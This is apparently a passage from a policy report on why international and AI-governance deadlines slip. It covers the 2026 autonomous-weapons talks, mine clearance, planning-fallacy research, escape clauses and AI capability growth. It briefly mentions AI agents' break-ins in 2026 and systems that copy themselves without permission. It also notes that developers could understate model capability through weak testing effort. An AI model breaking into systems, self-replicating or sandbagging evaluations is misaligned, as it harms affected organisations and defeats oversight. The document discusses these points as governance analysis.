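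Reaching consensus weakened the text. In the last week of the talks, the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that their changes removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since a rule that needs every state's agreement can demand no more than the least willing state will accept.

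### How many states wanted a treaty

Between 100 and 163 states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, depending on the question asked. The table draws on the Los Angeles Times, Anews, a 2026 paper by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*), and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Some counts include states outside the convention.

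| What states supported in 2026 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| A UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument | 163 |
| A legally binding instrument | 130 |
| Binding rules within a fairly short time | About 100 |
| Negotiations based on the experts' text | Over 70 |
| The formal proposal to begin negotiations, as sponsors | 7 |

Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more definite. A proposal always has fewer sponsors than supporters, so the last row understates support. But campaigners who count on 130 votes for a treaty could get fewer when governments have to choose a text and a date.

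In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). That group grew by at least two-thirds in the following year, so fading attention does not explain the missed target.

### The November 2026 review conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a treaty, and campaigners wanted states to finish within a year.

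Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that delegates had to meet informally to get around Russia's veto. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of states outside the convention. The procedural disputes left no time to review states' compliance with the existing protocols.

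The United States opposed binding rules too and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. But diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept, whereas Russia was not acting in good faith. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc.

News reports differ on whether France and Germany support binding rules. WGCU counted them among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable for such rules, while Antena 3 listed them as opponents of a new binding law. According to Stanciuc, France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, which probably explains the conflicting reports.

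In the final hours, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, recommend whether it should be binding, and report in 2028. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

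### Progress or another postponement?

Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement", though she accepted that others might view it less favorably. It can be seen as progress because the new mandate covers the instrument itself, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of one. The experts also now have to address the instrument's legal force, which they had put off for years. Russia also allowed the drafting to go ahead, even though it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions.

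Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and a campaigner quoted in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) called it a "nothing burger". The critics point out that any state can still block the text in 2028, as it could in 2026. Austria had warned in September that more deliberation would not settle the remaining disputes.

The new mandate's length is closer to the one year that campaigners wanted than to the five years that the United States wanted. But the United States and Russia conceded almost nothing on whether an agreement would be legally binding. The mandate therefore seems better understood as a postponement, although a detailed draft would still be useful if willing states later took it to another forum.

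Even a binding text adopted in 2028 would take time to enter into force. The ban on blinding lasers took almost three years after its adoption, and a similar wait would delay this text until about 2031. Any deadline for implementing it would be counted from then.

### How much of the delay comes from consensus

The consensus rule let a few states block a decision for all 128. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a two-thirds vote can tighten a limit even for the countries that voted against it. But allowing a vote does not guarantee that a treaty will be finished on time. The Pandemic Agreement came a year late, although the World Health Assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote.

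Supporters of a treaty also had a way to bypass the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, any state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of parties (currently 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. According to Stop Killer Robots, 66 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text.

That is a majority of one, and some of the 66 might not agree to a conference that Russia and the United States opposed. The conference might also choose to decide by consensus, which would restore the veto. Still, the consensus rule alone cannot explain twelve years of delay, because the states that wanted a treaty could have tried another route. They stayed largely because they wanted the countries that make the weapons to take part.

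### Treaties made without the major powers

Supporters of a mine ban gave up on reaching consensus in 1996. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they adopted the Mine Ban Treaty less than a year later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007, and governments adopted that ban 15 months later. RBC-Ukraine reported that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the American request for five years and cited 15 months as a feasible time for a treaty.

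Both treaties were concluded quickly, partly because the states most likely to object stayed away. Russia, China, India and the United States have joined neither. In 2021, diplomats warned that a separate treaty banning autonomous weapons would be of little use if only countries that did not make them joined.

A ban can still influence countries that have not joined it. WGCU notes that the United States, over time, stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. But that restraint was only a policy, which a government can change when its interests change. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and agreed to send antipersonnel mines in 2024.

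A major power that stays out of a treaty can also weaken the commitment of states that joined. If Russia had been bound by the Mine Ban Treaty and complied, the five nearby countries that have left it since 2025 would have had less reason to leave.

A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problems, and the behaviour of countries outside it would be harder to observe. Inspectors can recognise a landmine, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft with different software. According to Antena 3, China, Iran and Ukraine said they supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. If they were sincere, a separate treaty could include some countries with advanced drones. But countries risk little by supporting a protocol while Russia is certain to block it, and inviting these three to negotiate elsewhere would test their sincerity.

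### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, a group of research and advocacy organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Call asked governments to agree on international limits for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers left governments to choose the limits but suggested examples, including bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, on autonomous weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission.

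More than 200 people and over 70 organisations signed at the launch. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures did not commit any government to the date, so it is an aspirational target rather than a negotiating deadline.

By early December 2026, governments had publicly agreed to much less than was requested. The Geneva talks cover only one of the suggested limits and will settle nothing before 2028. The White House accord is voluntary and sets no international limits.

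The red lines campaign gave governments 15 months, as long as the cluster munitions ban took. But that ban covered a single type of weapon, and Norway had already invited governments to negotiate when the 15 months began. The red lines campaign had no draft treaty or host government when it launched, so its deadline was much less realistic.

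## Why dates move and money falls, and what differs for AI

Most of the dates in the cases above moved later, and one moved earlier. Where an agreement gives each country its own deadline, the table follows one or two countries. A dash means a column does not apply. xAI's promise was voluntary, so its ratio, counted from the signing at Seoul, is included only for comparison.

| Case | First date | Actual or current date | Slippage ratio | Extension clause | Outside monitoring | Source of money |
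|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine clearance, Cambodia | January 2010 | December 2030 | 3.1 | Up to 10 years each, any number | Committee of states, campaign groups | Foreign donors, national budget |
| Mine clearance, United Kingdom | March 2009 | November 2020 | 2.2 | Same | Same | National budget |
| Chemical weapons, United States | April 2007 | July 2023 | 2.6 | One, up to 5 years | OPCW inspectors | National budget |
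| Chemical weapons, Russia | April 2007 | September 2017 | 2.0 | One, up to 5 years | OPCW inspectors | National budget, foreign donors |
| Epidemic preparedness | June 2012 | No date since June 2016 | At least 3.9 for states still unfinished | Two, of 2 years each | Voluntary expert visits since 2016 | National budgets, aid |
| Nuclear security goal | April 2013 | Declared met in March 2014 | – | None | Non-governmental groups | National budgets, voluntary contributions |
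| CFCs, developed countries | 2000 | 1996 | 0.6 | None, but parties can vote to change dates | Committee of parties | Industry at home, assessed contributions for poorer countries |
| Methyl bromide, United States | 2010 | End of 2016 | About 1.5 | Exemptions, usually for one year | Technical committee | Growers |
| Company safety framework, xAI | February 2025 | August 2025 | 1.7 | None | Non-governmental groups | The company |
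| EU rules for high-risk AI uses | August 2026 | December 2027 | 1.7 | None, but legislators changed the law | National authorities, AI Office | Companies, public budgets |
| Autonomous weapons talks | End of 2026 | Report due in 2028 | – | – | – | – |

These cases suggest five explanations for delay: the work was larger than first known, the plans were too optimistic, parties could extend deadlines with little consequence, money was short, or a political or military shock disrupted the work. None explains every case.

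### Unknown work and optimistic plans

In some cases nobody knew the size of the task at the start. Cambodian crews kept finding minefields that were missing from their maps, and Japan has to locate its old shells in China before it can destroy them. But this doesn't explain every delay. The American Army knew which sites held its chemical weapons and still took 26 years to destroy them, and xAI only had to write a document.

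Researchers who study large construction projects disagree over a similar question. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, quoted in TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, divide their field into "evolutionists", who attribute overruns to changes in a project after its first budget, and "psycho-strategists", who attribute them to deception and unjustified optimism. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argue that the evidence for the optimism theory rests on flawed methods. A reply, *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, maintains that human bias is the root cause.

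The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric dam, combines the two theories. It argues that bias leads planners to underestimate how much work a project involves, and that the missing work later looks like a change in scope. By this reasoning, Cambodia should have expected unmapped minefields, since other countries had found them too. That seems fair, because planners can leave time for unmapped minefields without knowing where they are.

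The *planning fallacy* is the habit of expecting one's own project to go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would submit it. The students forecast 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, or 1.6 times as long. That second average leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 30 per cent finished by the date they had given. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, the students forecast 48.6 days on average, and about half took longer than that forecast too.

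In later experiments, the students blamed their past lateness on outside events that were unlikely to recur. Governments do much the same when they attribute a missed deadline to a natural disaster or a vaccination campaign. Each reason may be true, but the next plan may still allow too little time because something else will go wrong. The students' optimism disappeared when the researchers told them to connect their past experience with the new forecast. People who forecast when someone else would finish predicted a later date than the actual one. A committee of other states may therefore be more cautious about a clearance plan than the state that wrote it, though not necessarily more accurate.

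Buehler and colleagues also mention a political agreement, in which British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway would reach the west coast by 1881. Workers drove the last spike in 1885, so the railway took 14 years instead of 10, a ratio of 1.4.

Some planners deliberately understate costs and time to win approval, which *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) calls *strategic misrepresentation*. One engineer told a consultant that cost estimates were always too low because "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg debated the point with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had described the planning fallacy with Amos Tversky. They came to agree that optimism and deliberate distortion both matter, and that distortion is likely to dominate when a project is large and the political pressure is strong. Flyvbjerg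 also cautions that most of the experiments on optimism used students doing simple tasks, so it's unclear how far the results apply to large organisations.

The American chemical weapons programme fits his account reasonably well. Its officials were far too optimistic in 1985, when the programme was new, and too pessimistic in 2006, when they had a missed deadline to explain. This is only one programme, though, and the engineers of 1985 had much less experience than those of 2006.

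Optimism does not explain every case. Engineers replaced CFCs faster than anyone had predicted, and the talks on autonomous weapons stalled because powerful states opposed binding rules.

Flyvbjerg's remedy is to start from how long similar projects took and only then look at the details of the new one. His example is the Apollo moon programme. Engineers estimated its cost at $10 billion, and NASA's leaders told them to stop assuming that everything would work. The engineers raised the figure to $13 billion, the leaders raised it to $20 billion, and the programme stayed within budget.

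A country that gets a 20-year deadline instead of a ten-year one may simply start later, unless it also has demanding interim targets. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they finish about three-quarters of their projects on the day they are due.

### What an extension should cost

A state can get a mine-clearance extension with little more than paperwork and some embarrassment. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why that could be a problem. They study *escape clauses*, which let a country suspend part of what it promised without violating the agreement. An extension clause similarly lets a country postpone a deadline without violating the agreement.

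In their model, two countries agree to keep trade barriers low. Every year, industries in each country press their government to raise them, and neither government can predict how strong that pressure will be in later years. The governments therefore agree in advance on a penalty for using the escape clause. A government that accepts the penalty can protect an industry for a while and then return to the agreement without facing retaliation.

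The size of the penalty matters a great deal. Suppose leaving the agreement would cost a government 100 in lost future trade, while raising barriers would gain it 20 in a normal year, 60 in a bad year and 150 in a crisis.

- **With a penalty of 10**, the government uses the clause every year, and the agreement achieves very little.
- **With a penalty of 40**, it keeps its promise in normal years and uses the clause in bad years and crises. The agreement survives.
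- **With a penalty of 120**, it keeps its promise in normal and bad years. In a crisis, leaving is cheaper than paying, so it leaves.

Rosendorff and Milner conclude that the best penalty for using an escape clause is moderate, and that such clauses also make governments more willing to sign. Their evidence comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A country that used its main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept retaliation, and countries used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the antidumping rules, which require no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. The two are not perfect substitutes, because an antidumping case has to allege unfair pricing, but the difference in use is large.

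The extensions for mine clearance look like the low-penalty case, since 30 states have received 92 of them. The American exemptions for methyl bromide carried a higher penalty, because the government had to give a new justification for each one.

However, several parties were late even without easy extensions. Greece is still late in destroying its stockpiled mines, for which the treaty allows no extension. The United States and Russia overran the only extension they could get for destroying their chemical weapons. EU legislators had no extension clause to use, so they rewrote the AI Act. Easy extensions may prolong a delay, but removing them would not make a capable party meet its deadlines.

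Strict rules can also drive members out, as in the example with the high penalty. The Mine Ban Treaty allows no exceptions for using mines, and five states left when they felt threatened by Russia. A wartime exception might have kept them in, but it would have permitted mines when armies most want to use them. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that arms control agreements seldom have escape clauses because governments are less uncertain about future pressure at home. The withdrawals seem to conflict with that explanation, since opinion in those five countries changed a great deal after they joined.

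The model has two identical countries, and each loses when the other breaks its promise. In mine clearance, however, Peru loses nothing if Cambodia is late, so it has little reason to demand a penalty.

### Money and shocks

Lack of money helps explain the delays in Angola, in Russia during the 1990s and in many health ministries. It can't explain the British delay in the Falkland Islands or the delays in the American programme, which spent $42 billion. The Multilateral Fund, which is financed by assessed contributions, supported the phase-out of CFCs, one of the most punctual efforts in the table. But CFCs also had few producers and affordable substitutes, so we can't tell from this one success how much the method of funding contributed.

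Wars and changes of government delayed work in Libya, Ukraine and Afghanistan, and the American aid freeze stopped clearance in several countries within weeks. But the United Kingdom and the United States were many years late without a war or collapse at home to explain it. Shocks can also speed work up. The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought pledges to secure Russian weapons, the Ebola epidemic led to outside evaluations of health services, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 led companies to admit evaluators.

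Countries seem to miss first deadlines most often because the dates were optimistic, since negotiators usually chose one date for every country before anyone had surveyed the work. Later delays have more varied causes, and money and security matter much more for poor countries than for rich ones.

### Does money follow the news?

Anthony Downs's attention cycle implies that governments spend less on a problem when the public loses interest. This is hard to test because a terrible event attracts both news coverage and money. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) found a way to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the event itself.

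Two storms in India each affected about 40,000 people. The first killed 250 people in 1998, during a quiet news week. American television covered it, and the victims received American aid. The second killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks ignored the storm, and the American ambassador did not declare a disaster, which would have released aid.

Eisensee and Strömberg then examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American network news covered about a tenth of them, and the government's disaster office sent relief to about a fifth. They looked for something that would keep a disaster off the news without changing how much help its victims needed, and used two measures:

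- **The Olympic Games.** The Games fill airtime on dates fixed years ahead, and a flood in Bangladesh is no less serious because they are on.
- **News pressure.** This is the time that evening broadcasts gave to their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. It is high when a story like the O.J. Simpson verdict takes over the news.

When the top three items took 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. If news pressure affects relief only by keeping disasters off television, dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of coverage on the chance of relief, about 75 percentage points. During the Olympics, coverage fell by about 5 points and relief by about 6. The same division gives more than 100 points, which is impossible, so these estimates are imprecise. Using both measures together, Eisensee and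 Strömberg estimate the effect at about 68 points, with a margin of error of about 50 points either way.

This figure applies only to disasters that make the news when little else is happening. A huge earthquake will get aid whatever else is on television, and a small landslide probably won't get it either way. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think that coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points, which is still a serious distortion. They calculate that a disaster during the Olympics needs three times as many deaths as one at another time to have the same chance of relief.

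The effect of the Olympics remained after the study excluded the Summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which had caused political disputes. News pressure also still affected coverage when the study looked only at quieter periods, although the estimates from this smaller sample were less precise. That result makes it less likely that officials were too busy with a crisis to think about relief.

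The study has important limits as evidence about treaties. An ambassador could declare a disaster within days and release up to $25,000 at once, whereas clearing a country's mines has to be funded in budget after budget for decades. The study measures whether any relief arrived, but not how much or for how long. It covers one donor, in a period when most Americans got their international news from television.

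Its figures also suggest that aid does not always need publicity. The networks covered fewer than 5 per cent of droughts and about 30 per cent of volcanic disasters, but American relief went to 30 per cent of the droughts and 27 per cent of the volcanic disasters. Droughts killed far more people on average, so officials could evidently respond to severe need that viewers rarely saw.

The effect of attention on disaster relief fits the shift of mine clearance money towards Ukraine better than it fits a general decline in funding. A new war draws donors' attention away from old minefields, much as the Olympics draw it away from a storm. Attention explains two other cases poorly. American officials proposed cuts to nuclear security while the summits were still going on, and the Multilateral Fund kept raising similar amounts for thirty years, long after CFCs had left the headlines.

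Governments may also underfund prevention when public interest is high. The study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021) compared disasters, government spending and American election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though the study estimates that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. If voters elsewhere behave the same way, a health minister gains little political support from funding laboratories, even just after an epidemic.

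### Cases chosen because they were late

The table makes agreements with deadlines look worse than they are, because most of its rows describe well-known delays. Suppose parties miss 30 per cent of all deadlines. A sample of eight missed deadlines and two that were met would show a failure rate of 80 per cent.

The choice of countries has the same effect. Many states finished clearing their mines early, nearly all members of the Mine Ban Treaty report holding no stockpile, and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began on time. The ratios for Cambodia and the United States show how late a party can be and don't measure the average delay.

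Choosing only late cases also makes it harder to find causes. If every late agreement in a sample has an extension clause, the clause appears to cause delay, but agreements that met their deadlines may have one too. A fair estimate would need a list of all obligations with deadlines in a field, made before anyone knew which ones the parties had missed. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because states tend to sign agreements they expect to keep, as Downs and colleagues point out.

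### Capability grows while the deadline waits

If a country clears no mines for 16 months, it usually has the same number at the end, because nobody is laying new ones. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI are 16 months late, but AI models have kept improving in the meantime.

One way to measure the improvement is by the length of task a model can complete, counted as the time a human expert would need. In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months since late 2024, based on METR's data. Sixteen months then contain four doublings:

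2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

A model that could handle a one-hour task at the start would have a successor that could handle a 16-hour task at the end. The result is sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | METR's data, including Claude Mythos Preview | 16 times |
| 4.2 months | METR's data, without that model | 14 times |
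| 4.7 months | AISI's cybersecurity tasks, estimated in February 2026 | 11 times |
| 8 months | AISI's cybersecurity tasks, estimated in November 2025 | 4 times |

These figures do not measure risk or harm. The test tasks cover software and cybersecurity, whereas the postponed EU rules cover uses such as hiring and credit, where harm need not grow as fast as the test results. Harm also depends on who uses a system, what it can access, and how well others can defend themselves. AISI notes that defenders are already using recent models to find weaknesses in their own systems.

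The measurements are uncertain as well. AISI's cybersecurity suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human experts have been timed on them. The latest models solved nearly all of these tasks, so the suite can no longer measure their limits. AISI says its curve describes past results and warns against treating it as a forecast.

The calculation does show that a delay can change what a rule has to cover. If legislators postpone a rule for 16 months, it may have to cover systems that nobody had built when they wrote it. A slippage ratio of 1.7 may therefore matter more for AI than for mine clearance, though how much more depends on the rule.

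### Money, rivals and early rules

AI companies can pay for much of the safety work themselves. Cambodia's minefields produce no income, but a company that sells an AI model can include the cost of testing in the model's price. Lack of money is therefore a weak excuse for a large developer that publishes its safety framework late. The safety institutes and the EU's AI Office have less secure funding because they still depend on government budgets.

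Rivals also have more at stake. A company that puts off costly safety tests can release its model sooner and win customers from one that did the tests on time. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. Rosendorff and Milner's trade model therefore fits AI better than it fits mine clearance, and extending a deadline without a penalty would be more dangerous for AI. But the model also implies that a very harsh penalty could make a leading country or company abandon the agreement.

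Setting a date early can lock in the wrong rule. In three months, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks from eight months to 4.7, and two models then beat the new trend. A test or numerical threshold written into a treaty in 2025 might have been useless by the time the treaty entered into force. Some critics make a similar complaint about the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

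Waiting for the science to settle is an unattractive alternative, since governments have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without agreeing on a rule. The Montreal Protocol started with modest limits and tightened them by vote. This approach would suit AI if governments accepted changes they had voted against, but the United States and Russia have shown no sign of doing so for autonomous weapons.

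### Possible remedies and their weaknesses

**Extensions tied to measured progress.** A party would get more time only for work it had started and could not finish. Suppose an agreement requires a company to test a model for 20 dangerous abilities, and the company has completed 15 tests by the deadline. It could get six more months for the other five, but no extra time for a second model it had not begun to test. The tonnages for methyl bromide worked roughly like this.

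The main objection is that parties will work towards whatever is counted under the agreement. Ethiopia's record for land release improved enormously when officials cleaned up a database. A company could likewise complete the 15 easiest tests and leave the ones most likely to reveal a problem, so the parties would have to agree beforehand which tests come first.

**Duties triggered by capability.** A rule could take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability instead of on a certain date. It would then apply sooner if progress sped up and later if progress slowed, and nobody would need to forecast the year. Company frameworks already use this idea.

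However, the result of a test depends on how hard the tester tries. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so that it can compare models over time. In its larger simulated attacks it allows up to 100 million, and it thinks that more would improve performance further. A company could keep a model below a threshold by putting little effort into testing it. Ability can also rise without a new release, as when a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. An agreement would need to set the effort required for each test and make companies repeat the tests, preferably run by an outside evaluator.

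**Interim safeguards during a delay.** A party that needs more time could accept simpler precautions until it finishes. The parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted Russia's CFC exports while it was late in phasing out CFCs, and states that missed the final deadline for destroying their chemical weapons had to accept extra reporting and visits.

A temporary safeguard can end up replacing the full duty. Once companies have paid for the simpler version, they may lobby to keep it, and legislators may feel that the urgent part is done. An expiry date would help only if legislators were unwilling to extend it.

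Governments could pay for inspectors through assessed contributions set by an agreed scale, as they do for the Multilateral Fund, or developers could pay a levy. At 0.1 per cent of revenue, a company with sales of $50 billion would owe $50 million a year, whether or not AI safety was in the news.

The objection to the levy is that those who pay gain influence. Flyvbjerg cites research by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who found that firms forecasting the costs of public projects often stood to gain if the projects went ahead. An evaluator who depends on one developer for income has a similar reason to avoid reporting bad news. If the levy went into a common fund that assigned evaluators, they would no longer depend directly on the developers they evaluate, but a few large companies would still provide most of the money and could campaign together for a lower rate. Governments can also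 withhold assessed contributions, even when they clearly owe them.

**Multi-year budgets.** A laboratory or testing institute that knows its income for three years can hire permanent staff and depends less on what is in the news. Without that security, trained teams can disappear quickly, as they did when the United States suspended its demining grants. Rosendorff and Milner's argument about future uncertainty also applies here, since a donor may commit more readily if it can reduce its payment in a real emergency by accepting a known penalty.

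AI changes so fast that a three-year budget may pay for the wrong work. Test suites can become too easy within a year, and money reserved for one kind of risk may be hard to move to another. Unspent money also weakens the case for new contributions, as it did in the Multilateral Fund's latest round. An AI fund could guarantee salaries and basic equipment for several years and decide annually which tests to pay for, but donors would have to trust its managers with money that had no fixed purpose yet.
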